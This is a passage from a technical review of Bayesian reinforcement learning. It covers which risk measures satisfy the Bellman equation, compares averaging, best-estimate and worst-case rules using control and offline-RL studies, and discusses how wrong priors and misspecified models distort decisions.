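The proof uses small problems to find which properties a measure must have to satisfy the Bellman equation. Suppose one state always leads to another, whose value is uncertain. Under the equation, the score of the first state must be γ times the score of the second, so multiplying every value by a constant must multiply the score by the same constant. The entropic measure doesn't have this property. With a = 1, its score for the machine is 1.80, but its score for a machine that earns 2 per period is 3.18 instead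 of 3.60.

Now suppose a state leads to one of two others with equal probability, and the values of those two are independent. The equation holds only if the score of a sum of independent values equals the sum of their scores. CVaR does not have this property. For two independent quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1, the worst tenth of each averages 0.05, so their scores sum to 0.10. But the worst tenth of their sum averages 0.30, because both are rarely very low at once.

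Mu and colleagues (2024) proved that every monotone measure that adds up in this way is a weighted mixture of entropic measures, whose degrees of caution can range from the worst case through the average to the best case. Multiplying all values by a constant changes the degree of caution of every entropic measure except the worst case, the average and the best case, so only mixtures of those three can pass the first test.

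A third small problem rules out true mixtures. If a state leads to a valuable state with an unknown probability, the Bellman equation requires the score of a product of independent, non-negative quantities to equal the product of their scores. A measure that is half worst case and half average gives 0.25 for a quantity that is uniform between 0 and 1. For the product of two such independent quantities it gives 0.125, but the Bellman equation requires 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

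This leaves the three pure measures, which are the average, the worst case and the best case. In these small problems no run visits a state twice, so it makes no difference whether the model is fixed or redrawn. The machine can stay in the same state, and there the average fails for fixed models, since the Bellman equation turned 2.56 into 2.15. The worst case passes, because at X = 0 the equation gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 × 1 = 1, and the best case passes with 1 + 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 10. In both, the same extreme model applies in every period, so the owner learns nothing from the machine surviving a period that would change the score.

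When the Bellman equation holds, some memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state, and value iteration finds it efficiently. Percentile optimisation, by contrast, is NP-hard for both fixed and redrawn models, and the best policy may depend on the run's history. Benyamine and colleagues describe the computational difficulty as unknown for CVaR and the entropic measure across models.

The theorem applies only to Bellman equations on the physical states, so there are three ways to avoid it. One is to enlarge the state, as Rigter and colleagues did by adding the history and the adversary's budget, but the number of states then grows quickly. Another is to apply the measure at every step. This restores a Bellman equation, but the score no longer describes the policy's values across fixed models. In the machine example, the 1.48 for the worst half is not the policy's average value over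 the worst half of the models. The third is to give up the Bellman equation and follow the gradient of the original objective, as Wang and colleagues do. The objective keeps its original meaning, but the program may stop at a local optimum, and if the best policy needs memory, a search among memoryless policies will not find it.

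## Does averaging do better than the best estimate or the worst case?

Maximising J gives the highest average return if the prior is correct and the calculation is exact. This leaves open how large the advantage is, and whether it remains when the prior and the calculation are only approximate.

### Linear systems, where the most is proved

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared the three rules on linear systems with quadratic costs, the kind that Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie also studied. The decision maker does not know the system's matrices. They run N experiments with random controls, estimate the matrices by least squares, and draw an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true parameters with high probability. Each rule then picks a gain, the fixed matrix that turns the state into a control:

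- The best-estimate rule picks the gain that is optimal for the estimated system.
- Averaging picks the gain with the lowest average cost over systems spread uniformly across the ellipsoid.
- The worst-case rule looks at a gain's shortfall in each system, which is its cost minus the lowest cost possible there. It picks the gain whose largest shortfall in the ellipsoid is smallest.

The average here is over a confidence ellipsoid, not an exact posterior. A Gaussian posterior would not work because, for any gain, it gives some probability to systems that the gain cannot stabilise. Those systems have infinite long-run cost, so every gain would have an infinite average cost. The ellipsoid avoids this as long as one gain can stabilise every system inside it. With 18 unknown parameters and 95% confidence, however, the uniform distribution over the ellipsoid has a standard deviation of about four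 standard errors in each direction, so averaging over it is more cautious than a Bayesian average would be.

Fujinami and colleagues give an example with one state variable. The next state is ax + u plus noise, the cost per period is x² + 1000u², and the true a is 1.05. If the estimate of a is 1.01, the best-estimate gain is −0.042. The true state is then multiplied by 1.008 each period, so it grows without limit. To compare the other rules, suppose the confidence interval for a runs from 0.91 to 1.11.

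| Rule | Gain | Cost if a = 1.01 | Cost if a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | −0.042 | 43.9 | infinite |
| Average over the interval | −0.140 | 84.5 | 119.7 |
| Smallest worst shortfall | −0.153 | 92.1 | 125.1 |
| Smallest worst cost | −0.213 | 127.0 | 154.8 |
| Optimal for the true a | | 43.9 | 112.4 |

Averaging gives almost twice the minimum loss if the estimate is right, but only 6% more than the minimum if the estimate is slightly too low, in which case the best-estimate gain fails completely.

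With ample data, the excess cost of each rule has an upper bound that falls in proportion to 1/N. Up to constant factors, the leading terms are

best estimate and averaging: tr(HF⁻¹)/N

worst case: d × ‖HF⁻¹‖/N

H measures how much designing the controller for slightly wrong parameters raises the cost. F, the Fisher information, measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameters, and d is the number of unknown parameters. The trace adds up the contributions of errors in all directions, whereas the worst-case bound multiplies the largest contribution by d. If one direction contributes 10 and 17 others contribute 1 each, the trace expression gives 27/N and the worst-case bound gives 180/N. The two are equal when there is only one unknown parameter.

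Fujinami and colleagues proved the bounds for averaging and for the worst-case rule. Wagenmaker and colleagues had shown in 2021 that no method of turning such data into a controller can improve on the rate tr(HF⁻¹)/N, so averaging matches the best possible rate as N grows, except possibly for a constant factor. The earlier bound for worst-case control shrank only as 1/√N. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the remaining gap between the two bounds reflects a real difference in performance, but they have no lower bound for worst-case control that would prove it.

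The conjecture is doubtful for the worst-case rule they define. Close to the estimate, a gain's shortfall is nearly quadratic in its distance from the ideal gain, and the ellipsoid is symmetric around the estimate, so the gain with the smallest worst shortfall should be very close to the best-estimate gain. The more usual rule minimises the worst cost, so its gain remains biased towards systems with high control costs. In the example, shrinking the interval from ±0.1 to ±0.01 takes about 100 times as much data. The distance from the best-estimate gain then falls from 0.097 to 0.003 for averaging, from 0.111 to 0.003 for the shortfall rule, and from 0.170 to only 0.014 for the worst-cost rule.

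The bounds hold only after a certain amount of data, which Fujinami and colleagues call the burn-in time. For the best estimate, the proved burn-in grows with ‖P‖¹⁰, where ‖P‖ is large for systems that are hard to control. For worst-case control, it grows with ‖P‖⁴ or 1/r², whichever is larger. Here r is how far the parameters can move while a single controller of a certain type still stabilises every system within that distance. The larger of these two terms is often much less than ‖P‖¹⁰, which supports the view that worst-case control can stabilise a system sooner.

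The burn-in proved for averaging scales as ‖P‖¹¹ times a further factor, which is worse than for the best estimate. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the true burn-in lies between those of the other two rules. They could not prove this because they could not rule out a controller that does well across most of the region but very badly near the true system. All these figures are amounts of data that are sufficient but not necessary, and they can be extremely loose. In the one-variable example, the general theory guarantees an r of only 2 × 10⁻¹³, while a direct calculation gives 0.75.

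The evidence that averaging helps with little data therefore comes from simulation. In 500 repetitions on a system with three state variables, averaging and worst-case control both stabilised the system after fewer experiments than using the best estimate did. Averaging then improved faster than worst-case control and eventually matched the best estimate's rate of improvement. But the simulated worst-case rule used only 30 points drawn from the 18-dimensional ellipsoid. Such a small sample is not symmetric around the estimate, which may partly explain why worst-case control improved more slowly.

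A second simulation, repeated 100 times, used a pendulum of unknown mass and length under unknown gravity. Averaging over 15 sampled pendulums again beat the best estimate when data were scarce, but later the two improved at the same rate. The researchers did not test a worst-case rule here, and they set the width of the sampling region by hand.

Later work has mostly focused on computing the averaged controller. The gradient method of Fujinami and colleagues had no proof of convergence. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves convergence for policies that use a limited stretch of recent history. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) argues that the earlier method minimises a substitute for the average cost, which limits how much the method can gain from parallel computing.

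### Small problems with a known answer

Valdettaro and Faisal compared their gradient method with three alternatives: the best-estimate policy, the mean model's optimal policy, and Delage and Mannor's second-order correction. On the grid with the cliff, they set the probability of a push to 0.25 and generated 50 data sets of each size. The gradient method achieved the highest posterior average return, and its lead was largest on small data sets. Because the method maximises posterior average return, this result shows that the optimiser works but doesn't show that its policies do better in the true environment.

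Their second test did measure true performance. They created environments with five states and five actions, drawing the transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution. They recorded each combination of state and action between one and ten times, so the data sets contained 25 to 250 transitions. For each size, they generated 250 environments and ran every policy in the environment that had produced its data.

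With little data, the averaging policy earned the most. The best-estimate and mean-model policies started far behind but improved greatly as the data grew, while the second-order policy stayed slightly behind throughout. The mean-model policy led slightly with plenty of data, but this is a search error, because the averaging policy should have the highest posterior average of any memoryless policy.

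The true environments came from a known distribution, so an agent that uses this distribution as its prior and averages over it exactly must do best on average. The experiment shows how large the advantage is and how soon it fades, but it does not test what happens with a poor prior.

Valdettaro and Faisal also tried a form of value iteration from Dimitrakakis (2011) that averages over sampled models at every step. It did worse than the gradient method on the grid except when data were plentiful. Its theory would have required about 10¹⁴ sampled models, but they had enough compute for only 32,768.

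They did not test a worst-case rule, but we can add one to the machine example. Suppose the owner sees a few one-period trials of identical machines before answering the offer of 2. The table gives the average value obtained when X is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Trials seen | Posterior average | Best estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | no estimate | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
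| 2 | 2.76 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.00 |

An owner who knew X would average 2.90. Averaging and the best estimate lead to different decisions only when the results are close to break-even. After one survival in two trials, the best estimate of X is 0.5, which gives a value of 1.82, so an owner who uses it sells a machine worth 2.18 on average. After four trials, the difference between these two rules is only 0.01. The worst-case owner always sells, and so gains nothing from the data.

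### Simulated robots without a penalty

Larger problems allow neither an exact posterior nor an exact optimum. Most methods for learning from fixed data therefore add caution, usually by subtracting a penalty wherever the models disagree. Ni and colleagues designed NEUBAY to do without one, after their slot-machine experiment had shown how a penalty can stop an agent from trying a better option. Training works as follows:

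1. Train 128 neural networks on the data and keep the 100 that best predict held-out transitions.
2. For each simulated run, pick one network and keep it to the end. Start from a random point in a recorded run, and give the policy the history up to that point.
3. Let the policy act until the run ends or the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.
4. Update the policy and its critic, the network that estimates returns, on a mixture of real and simulated experience.

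The simulated runs are unusually long. Cautious methods typically stop after 1 to 20 steps, before the model's errors build up. NEUBAY's runs often last for hundreds of steps. The reason lies in how the critic learns. After a run of H steps, its target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ × (critic's estimate at the end)

Training pushes the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly, including ones it overrates. Without a penalty to discourage this, the last term, which is the critic's estimate, can inflate the target, and the next round of training then builds on the inflated value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last term has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps but only 0.08 after 256, so a long run relies mainly on the model's predicted rewards.

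This helps only if the model stays accurate. To keep it accurate, NEUBAY uses layer normalisation as well as the cutoff in step 3. Layer normalisation rescales values inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without layer normalisation, the largest prediction errors grew explosively in 16 of 18 tests.

Long runs were essential. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cutoff to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, runs shrank to roughly 1 to 10 steps. The average score on the D4RL running and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the method scored 5 or less on 16 of the 28 data sets in the comparison. In these cases, the critic's estimates were far above the policies' actual returns.

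The full benchmark covers 33 data sets, scored on the same scale as before, where a strong reference policy gets about 100.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best rival average |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic arm (6) | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6) | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's average score was lower than the best rival's on every benchmark. It set a new best mean score on 7 of the 33 data sets, but only three of these gains were statistically significant, and four were smaller than two points. The largest gain, from 95.5 to 106.4 on a two-legged walker with data from a mediocre policy, was not significant because NEUBAY's scores there varied widely between training runs. The rivals' scores come from earlier publications, some of which used longer training and some shorter.

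These results do not compare the three rules directly. Most of the rival methods use moderate penalties, not the strict worst case. RAMBO comes closest to a worst-case rule, because it alters its models during training to lower the policy's estimated performance. It averaged 68.9 on the D4RL tasks and 11.2 in the maze, well below NEUBAY. The comparison does not include NEUBAY with a single network, which would isolate the best-estimate rule.

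Coverage, the range of situations and actions in the data, explains part of the pattern. Ni and colleagues counted how often NEUBAY was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

| Type of data | Data sets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| From poor policies | 11 | 5 |
| From mediocre or good policies, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| From mediocre or good policies, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

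The narrow group includes five of the six maze data sets. The robot gets no reward in these mazes until it reaches the goal. In the failed runs that Ni and colleagues examined, it often stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls. NEUBAY scored almost zero on both data sets from the largest maze.

### What more models and a penalty change

Ni and colleagues then varied the ensemble size and added a penalty for disagreement. They left out five data sets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.

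| Tasks | 100 models, no penalty | 20 models | 5 models | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12) | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 80.4 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9) | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 42.5 |
| Robotic arm (3) | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 3.2 | 12.0 |

Using more models improved results on every benchmark, as expected if the ensemble approximates a posterior. A small penalty barely changed the D4RL average, and a large one hurt performance on every benchmark.

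The effect of a penalty varied widely between data sets. On hopper-medium, which has narrow data from a one-legged robot, a penalty of 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Penalties also raised the score on random hopper data from 24.5 to 48.2 and one robotic-arm score from 20.8 to 35.9, but each of these gains needed a different penalty. Choosing the best of the five tested settings for each D4RL data set would bring the average to 86.8, above the best competing method's 83.6. That figure is too optimistic, because picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select ones that were high by chance. But Ni and colleagues had tuned the remaining settings for the version without a penalty, which puts the penalised versions at a disadvantage.

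NEUBAY also includes some caution. Its critic has ten networks, and each training target uses the lower of two networks' estimates. Ni and colleagues regard this as a way to stabilise training, but acknowledge that it can make the estimates slightly too low.

A more serious limit on all these comparisons is that the researchers used the true environment to choose the settings. For each D4RL running or hopping data set, they tried 15 combinations of a learning rate and a share of real data, ran the resulting policies in that environment, and reported the best combination. The rivals' developers used the same kind of tuning, so the ranking may still be fair. But a decision maker without access to the true environment should expect lower scores. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing settings by their performance under the learned posterior instead, but have not yet tested this.

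Other results support parts of NEUBAY's approach but do not replicate it. ADM-v2, developed at the same time, also performed well with very long simulated runs, but it kept a penalty, and the long runs helped most when that penalty was strong. PSPO, the method that reweights its models, dropped the disagreement penalty but still penalised departures from the policy that generated the data. The position paper by Ni and colleagues cites NEUBAY as evidence that Bayesian learning from fixed data is practical, but the two papers share authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

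### Data, coverage and the cost of failure

With plenty of relevant data, the best estimate or the mean model is a reasonable default, since averaging takes more computation and changes little. How much data is enough depends on the decision. In the one-variable control problem, the best-estimate gain of −0.042 stabilises every system with a positive a below 1.042. An interval for a of 1.01 ± 0.01 is therefore narrow enough to rely on that gain, but 1.01 ± 0.1 is too wide because it includes values above 1.042.

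Averaging helps most clearly when data are scarce but the sampled models still include one close to the true environment. A large data set does not guarantee that they will. Hopper-medium contains a million transitions, yet the penalised policy did much better there than averaging, probably because all the data came from one policy and the ensemble had little basis for predicting what would happen under others. A penalty is worth trying in such cases, but it does not reliably help, and it made the results worse in the maze, where the data were also narrow.

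A high cost of failure is not enough by itself to justify the worst-case rule, because J already includes that cost. Suppose a new treatment policy gains 10 over the usual one each time it succeeds and loses 1,000 each time it fails. It is worth using if the probability of failure is below about 1%. The prior for that probability is uniform, and every trial so far has succeeded. The rules differ in how many such trials they require:

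| Rule | Successful trials needed |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 |
| Posterior average | 100 |
| Worst case within a one-sided 95% limit | 301 |
| Worst case over all probabilities | never |

One success is clearly too little evidence for this kind of gamble. Whether 100 is enough depends on the prior. If the uniform prior is roughly right for treatments like this one, waiting for 301 trials gives up gains for no good reason. If failures tend to appear only in patients unlike those in the trials, even 301 successes may be too few.

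## What happens when the model is wrong?

A long record of successful trials can lead to a bad decision if the trials didn't cover the conditions the machine will face. Suppose the machine's owner has results from 100 one-period trials, all on new machines, and 99 survived. Starting from the uniform belief, the posterior average value of running the machine is 8.6, and even the 5% quantile is 7.1, so the owner turns down an offer of 5. But these machines have a part that always wears out by the end of the fourth period. With a survival probability of 0.99 in each of the first three periods and 0 in the fourth, running the machine is worth only 3.4, so the owner should have sold.

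The owner mistakenly considered only models in which X stays constant as the machine ages. The machine wears out, so none of those models is correct. A posterior can also be wrong because the prior gives the true model too little weight, or because the program approximates the posterior poorly. These failures need different remedies. More data usually correct a poor prior, but they can make the owner even more confident in the wrong answer.

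### A poor prior

Suppose X really is constant for each machine, but low values are more common than the owner thinks. The correct prior is the uniform prior updated on one imaginary breakdown.

| Trials seen | Value under the uniform prior | Value under the correct prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| 4 of 8 survived | 1.95 | 1.79 |
| 49 of 98 survived | 1.83 | 1.82 |

Without data, the owner refuses an offer of 2 and loses 0.35 on average. After eight trials the owner sells under either prior, and after 98 the two priors give almost the same value.

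Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, worked out how much a wrong prior can cost an agent that learns as it acts. Their main example is Thompson sampling, which here draws a new model at every step. If rewards average between 0 and 1 and the run has H steps, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

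2 × H² × ε

Here ε is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The agent may choose a different action at any of the H steps, so the chance that the run goes differently is at most 2Hε. A run that goes differently can lose up to H, which gives the second factor of H. With ten steps and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps the bound is 200, more than the agent could earn in total, so it is uninformative. The researchers also constructed priors for which the loss grows with H², so no general bound for Thompson sampling can be much better. For algorithms that base each action on n posterior samples, the bound is n times as large.

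An agent that maximises J exactly is less sensitive. Changing the prior by ε changes the average return of any fixed rule by at most ε times the range of possible returns. The agent's rule is the best one under the wrong prior, so under the correct prior it falls short of the best by at most twice that amount. This bound grows with H rather than H², but it is still loose. For the machine without data, ε is 0.25 and the range is 9, so the bound is 4.5, while the actual loss is 0.35.

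A decision maker who faces many similar problems can estimate the prior from the earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a slot-machine problem with six arms and ten pulls, in which the payouts of the first three arms were strongly correlated, as were those of the other three. An agent that learned the average payouts from earlier problems but treated the arms as independent performed much worse than one that also learned the correlations. After 5,000 earlier problems, the agent that learned the correlations did about as well as one that knew the correct prior. A prior with the right averages can therefore still lead to worse performance if it omits how the unknown quantities are related.

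### Two priors for the same patients

The sepsis study had only one fixed data set, and Valdettaro and Faisal found that the prior changed both the policy and its predicted value. They had already excluded any treatment that doctors had used fewer than five times in a given state. Their first prior allowed a patient to move from any state to any of the 752 states and gave every move the same Dirichlet parameter. They set this parameter to 0.072, the value that made the recorded data most probable.

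Over 752 states, this adds up to 54 imaginary observations for every combination of state and treatment. If doctors had used a treatment five times in some state, about 91% of the posterior probability would still lie on outcomes that no patient had experienced. For a very ill patient, many of those outcomes are improvements. The policy could therefore prefer a treatment that doctors had tried only a few times, without success, to one with a long record of occasional success. In one state, the new policy had a predicted survival probability of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the best-estimate policy. Valdettaro and Faisal traced this to a rarely used treatment and considered the prediction unreasonable.

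Their second prior allowed only death and the next states that appeared in the records, and gave each a parameter of 1. Suppose a treatment was used five times, led to three different states, and nobody died. The posterior mean probability of death is then 1/9, or 11%. After 500 such uses, it is 0.2%. This prior therefore discourages rarely used treatments even without an outer risk measure. With this prior, the policy that maximised the posterior average had predicted survival about 2.1% higher than the best-estimate policy on average across states, and 17.8% higher in the state that gained most.

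These gains are predictions under the second prior, not results from patients. Few doctors would believe that a treatment nobody has died from kills one patient in nine, so the prior reflects caution more than belief, and its average is not what they would expect to happen. But the first prior, which the researchers had fitted to the data, led to worse treatment recommendations. The fitting procedure could adjust only one number, and no value of that number could reflect the fact that most of the 752 states are implausible outcomes for a given patient. Valdettaro and Faisal leave open how to choose a prior for such problems.

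### Where the posterior goes when no model is right

If no model is correct, the posterior usually concentrates on the one closest to the truth in *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a true distribution g and a model p, this is

KL(g, p) = Σ g(y) × ln( g(y) / p(y) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model from the truth measures how much lower the log-probability of an observation is under the model than under the truth, on average. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over n observations, the log odds therefore shift towards the model with the smaller divergence by about n times the difference between the two divergences.

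*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses an example with two candidate probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, which we can apply to a machine with a constant X. Each survival multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each breakdown divides them by four. If the true X is 0.6, 50 trials produce on average 30 survivals and 20 breakdowns, which put the odds in favour of 0.8 at about a million to one. The owner is then almost certain that running the machine is worth 3.57, but its true value is 2.17.

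If the true X is 0.5, the two models are equally close to the truth. After 100 trials, the number of survivals typically differs from the number of breakdowns by about ten, which again gives odds of a million to one, but which model they favor depends on chance. With more trials, the favored model keeps changing. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under a wrong model the posterior need not converge to any distribution, and *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that it can alternate between equally close models forever.

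For a finite list of models, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives simple conditions for concentration: one model is strictly the closest, every model has some prior probability, and all the divergences are finite. With infinitely many models, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by example in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* that the usual assumption about the prior is not enough to guarantee concentration. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves concentration under further conditions and shows how fast it happens.

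Even when the posterior concentrates, the closest model may lead to poor decisions. With one-period trials of new machines, the closest model is X = 0.99. If the owner instead watched many machines until they broke down, the closest constant X would be 0.746, because that is the overall share of periods the machines survive. Running the machine would then appear to be worth 3.04 when its true value is 3.39, so an owner with unlimited data of this better kind would wrongly accept an offer of 3.20. X = 0.784 would give the correct value but fits the recorded lifetimes less well. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* that learners typically select the model with the lowest prediction error, although in practice the available models often cannot capture the true dynamics.

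Both the closest model and any guarantee of convergence depend on where the data come from. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a cautious method whose posterior converges to the true dynamics of the training environment, with near-optimal performance there. That guarantee doesn't cover a different environment, such as an old machine when the training data came from a new one.

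### Why a narrow posterior defeats caution

With ten times as many trials of new machines and the same share of survivals, the posterior average for the ageing machine rises from 8.6 to 9.1 and the 5% quantile from 7.1 to 8.7, so the owner's cautious estimate moves further from the truth. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, in models with a fixed number of parameters, more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally do not reduce the effect of a wrong model.

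An outer risk measure cannot protect the owner from possibilities that the posterior leaves out. After the original 100 trials, the posterior probability that running is worth less than 5 is below one in 10,000. The criterion of Depeweg and colleagues, which penalises differences between models, has the same limitation, because it is linked to forecast errors only if the true system is a draw from the posterior. In this example, the posterior standard deviation of the value is 0.8, but the forecast is wrong by 5.2.

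A wrong forecast leads to a wrong decision only when it changes which choice looks best. The owner makes a mistake only if the offer is between 3.4 and 8.6, because outside that range the wrong model and the true one lead to the same choice. Banerjee and Gopalan, in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, identify conditions under which standard methods for slot-machine problems still learn to act well even when their reward estimates are arbitrarily far off.

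### Policies that confirm their own mistakes

An adaptive policy produces part of its own data, so a wrong model also affects what the decision maker sees next. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what can happen to an agent that uses Thompson sampling with two models. One of their illustrations is a firm that chooses between a high and a low price while it learns about demand. With some simple numbers for the average daily profit, the possibilities look like this:

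| | Profit at the high price | Profit at the low price | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 | Low |
| Model A | 1 | 0 | High |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | Low |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | High |
| Model D | 1 | 3 | Low |

Suppose the firm considers only models A and B. If it believes A, it charges the high price and earns 1 a day, as A predicts. If it believes B, it charges the low price and earns 2 a day, as B predicts. The data from each price support the model that led the firm to charge it, so the firm eventually settles on one model, and the early results determine which. If it settles on A, it forever earns 1 a day less than it would at the low price.

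Now suppose the firm considers only C and D. If it believes C, it charges the high price and expects to earn 3, but it earns 1, which is what D predicts. It switches to D and charges the low price. At that price it expects to earn 3 but earns 2, which is what C predicts, so it switches back. The firm's belief never settles, even though demand is stable and the firm has unlimited data.

In both cases the total loss can grow in proportion to time. If one model is closer to the truth at both prices, the belief converges on it, and the firm does well only if the right price is optimal under that model. Dai and colleagues say that this classification also holds for other rules that choose actions from the posterior. Under some symmetry assumptions, they expect that with many models the belief settles on one model or a small group more often than it keeps moving among all of them.

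### More flexible models can do worse

Adding models in order to include the truth, or something close to it, can make the results worse, as Grünwald and van Ommen found in a simple problem. Their program predicted a number Y from an input between −1 and 1. For half the data points, the input was random and Y was pure noise around 0. The other half lay at (0, 0), with no noise. The best prediction was therefore always 0. The program's models were polynomial curves of every degree up to 50, including the flat line at 0, but they all assumed the same amount of noise for every input.

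After 100 observations, the posterior average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly, although the flat line had substantial prior probability. When the researchers trained the program only on the noisy points, for which the assumption about noise was correct, it did very well. Adding 50 points that lay exactly on the right line caused the bad predictions.

A single curve with constant noise cannot be precise at 0 and uncertain elsewhere. But complex curves can agree near 0 and differ elsewhere, so an average over them approximates the true pattern of noise. This average assigns a higher probability to the observed data than any single curve, so Bayes' rule gives the complex curves more weight, even though the predictions of Y get worse.

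In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used up to 50 or 100 separate input variables instead of powers of one input. The extra variables did no harm when the noise assumption was correct, but when it was wrong, the posterior needed far more data to recover with 100 variables than with 50. They conclude from these simulations, without a proof, that with unlimited variables it might never recover. They also say that they deliberately chose an example likely to cause problems, and that whether the same thing happens with real data needs further study.

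### Errors that an ensemble shares

When an ensemble of neural networks approximates the posterior, its quality depends on how correlated the networks' errors are. Suppose each network's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 3 and an independent part with standard deviation 1. The networks' predictions then have a spread of about 1, so the ensemble appears about three times as accurate as it is. Averaging five networks gives an error with standard deviation 3.03, and averaging 100 gives 3.00. Adding networks improves the estimate of how much such networks disagree, but their disagreement does not measure the error they share.

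Networks in an ensemble usually have the same design and learn from the same records, so they are likely to share errors where there are few records. The networks of Festor and colleagues are an extreme case, as they hardly disagreed even with 25 recorded moves. Valdettaro and Faisal followed that disagreement during training and found that it rose and fell with the training error, so it mainly measured how far training had progressed. Wizgall and colleagues included systematic error in their measure of model uncertainty. Networks can share this error too, since a predictor can repeat the same mistake no matter how often it is retrained.

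The results with simulated robots are consistent with errors shared across the networks but do not measure them. On the narrow hopper-medium data, NEUBAY did much better with a small penalty for disagreement between the networks, which suggests that its unpenalised average was too optimistic. A penalty can work if the networks disagree at least somewhat where they are wrong, but it cannot correct a mistake that all of them make in the same way.

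PSPO reweights its ten networks but gives no weight to any other model. The true dynamics almost certainly differ from all ten, so here a poor approximation has the same effect as a wrong set of models. Lin and colleagues warn that the networks' predictions may be unreliable beyond the data. If all ten networks predict that a robot will stay upright, reweighting them cannot produce a prediction that it will fall.

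### Checking the model and enlarging it

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* argues that, because models are almost always wrong, researchers must test them outside the Bayesian calculation. Bayes' rule compares the candidate models with each other, so one will rank highest even if all of them are wrong. A predictive check instead tests whether the real data look like data that the fitted model would produce.

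For the owner of the ageing machine, the result of checking the model depends on the data. More one-period trials of new machines would fit the model perfectly. But if the owner ran two machines until they broke down and both failed by the end of the fourth period, that outcome would have had a probability of only 0.8% under the model, or 0.1% with three machines. Three complete lifetimes are therefore more informative than another 1,000 trials of new machines. A check can reveal a problem only in situations that the data cover, and the decision may depend on situations that nobody has observed.

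If the owner suspects ageing, they can use a separate survival probability for each period of the machine's life, with independent uniform priors. The 100 trials then apply only to the first period, and the value of running falls from 8.6 to 2.6. The owner now correctly accepts the offer of 5. But an owner whose machines have a constant X of 0.98 would also accept it and give up about 3.5.

The owner could also keep both models and give each a prior probability. Both predict the one-period trials equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, no matter how many such trials there are. Accepting the offer of 5 maximises J only if the probability of the ageing model is at least 60%. Including both models replaces the misspecification with a choice of prior, which these data cannot inform. But the owner now knows that the decision depends on how likely the ageing model is,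 and can ask an engineer about it.

This is a simple *sensitivity analysis*, in which the decision maker changes the assumptions and sees whether the conclusion changes. Jewson distinguishes informal analyses, where the decision maker tries whatever alternatives come to mind, from formal ones, which cover a family of models around the original or measure the effect of very small changes. Formal analyses of the model, as opposed to the prior, are rare. One difficulty is that parameters often mean different things in different models, so it is easier to compare the models' predictions.

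### Tempered and generalised posteriors

Other remedies change Bayes' rule itself. A *tempered posterior* raises the probability of the data to a power w, called the learning rate:

new belief ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^w

With w = 0.1, each observation counts as a tenth of an observation. This is useful when the model's main error is treating related observations as independent. Suppose 100 trials come from ten batches of ten machines, and all the machines in a batch either survive or fail together. An owner who treats the results as 100 independent trials gets a standard deviation of 0.05 for X. There are only ten independent results, so the correct figure is about 0.16, and w = 0.1 gives roughly that.

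Jewson explains why such errors are common. With plenty of data, the posterior under a wrong model is still bell-shaped and centred on the closest model, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one data set to another. A single learning rate generally cannot correct the width for several parameters at once, so some methods adjust the shape of the likelihood instead.

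Tempering helps the owner of the ageing machine only for a while. With w = 0.1, the 99 survivals and one breakdown give an average value of 6.2 and a 5% quantile of 3.1. An owner who uses the quantile would now sell for 5, but one who uses the average still would not. The posterior still moves towards the same wrong model, only ten times more slowly, so 1,000 trials with the same share of survivals give exactly the original posterior, with an average of 8.6.

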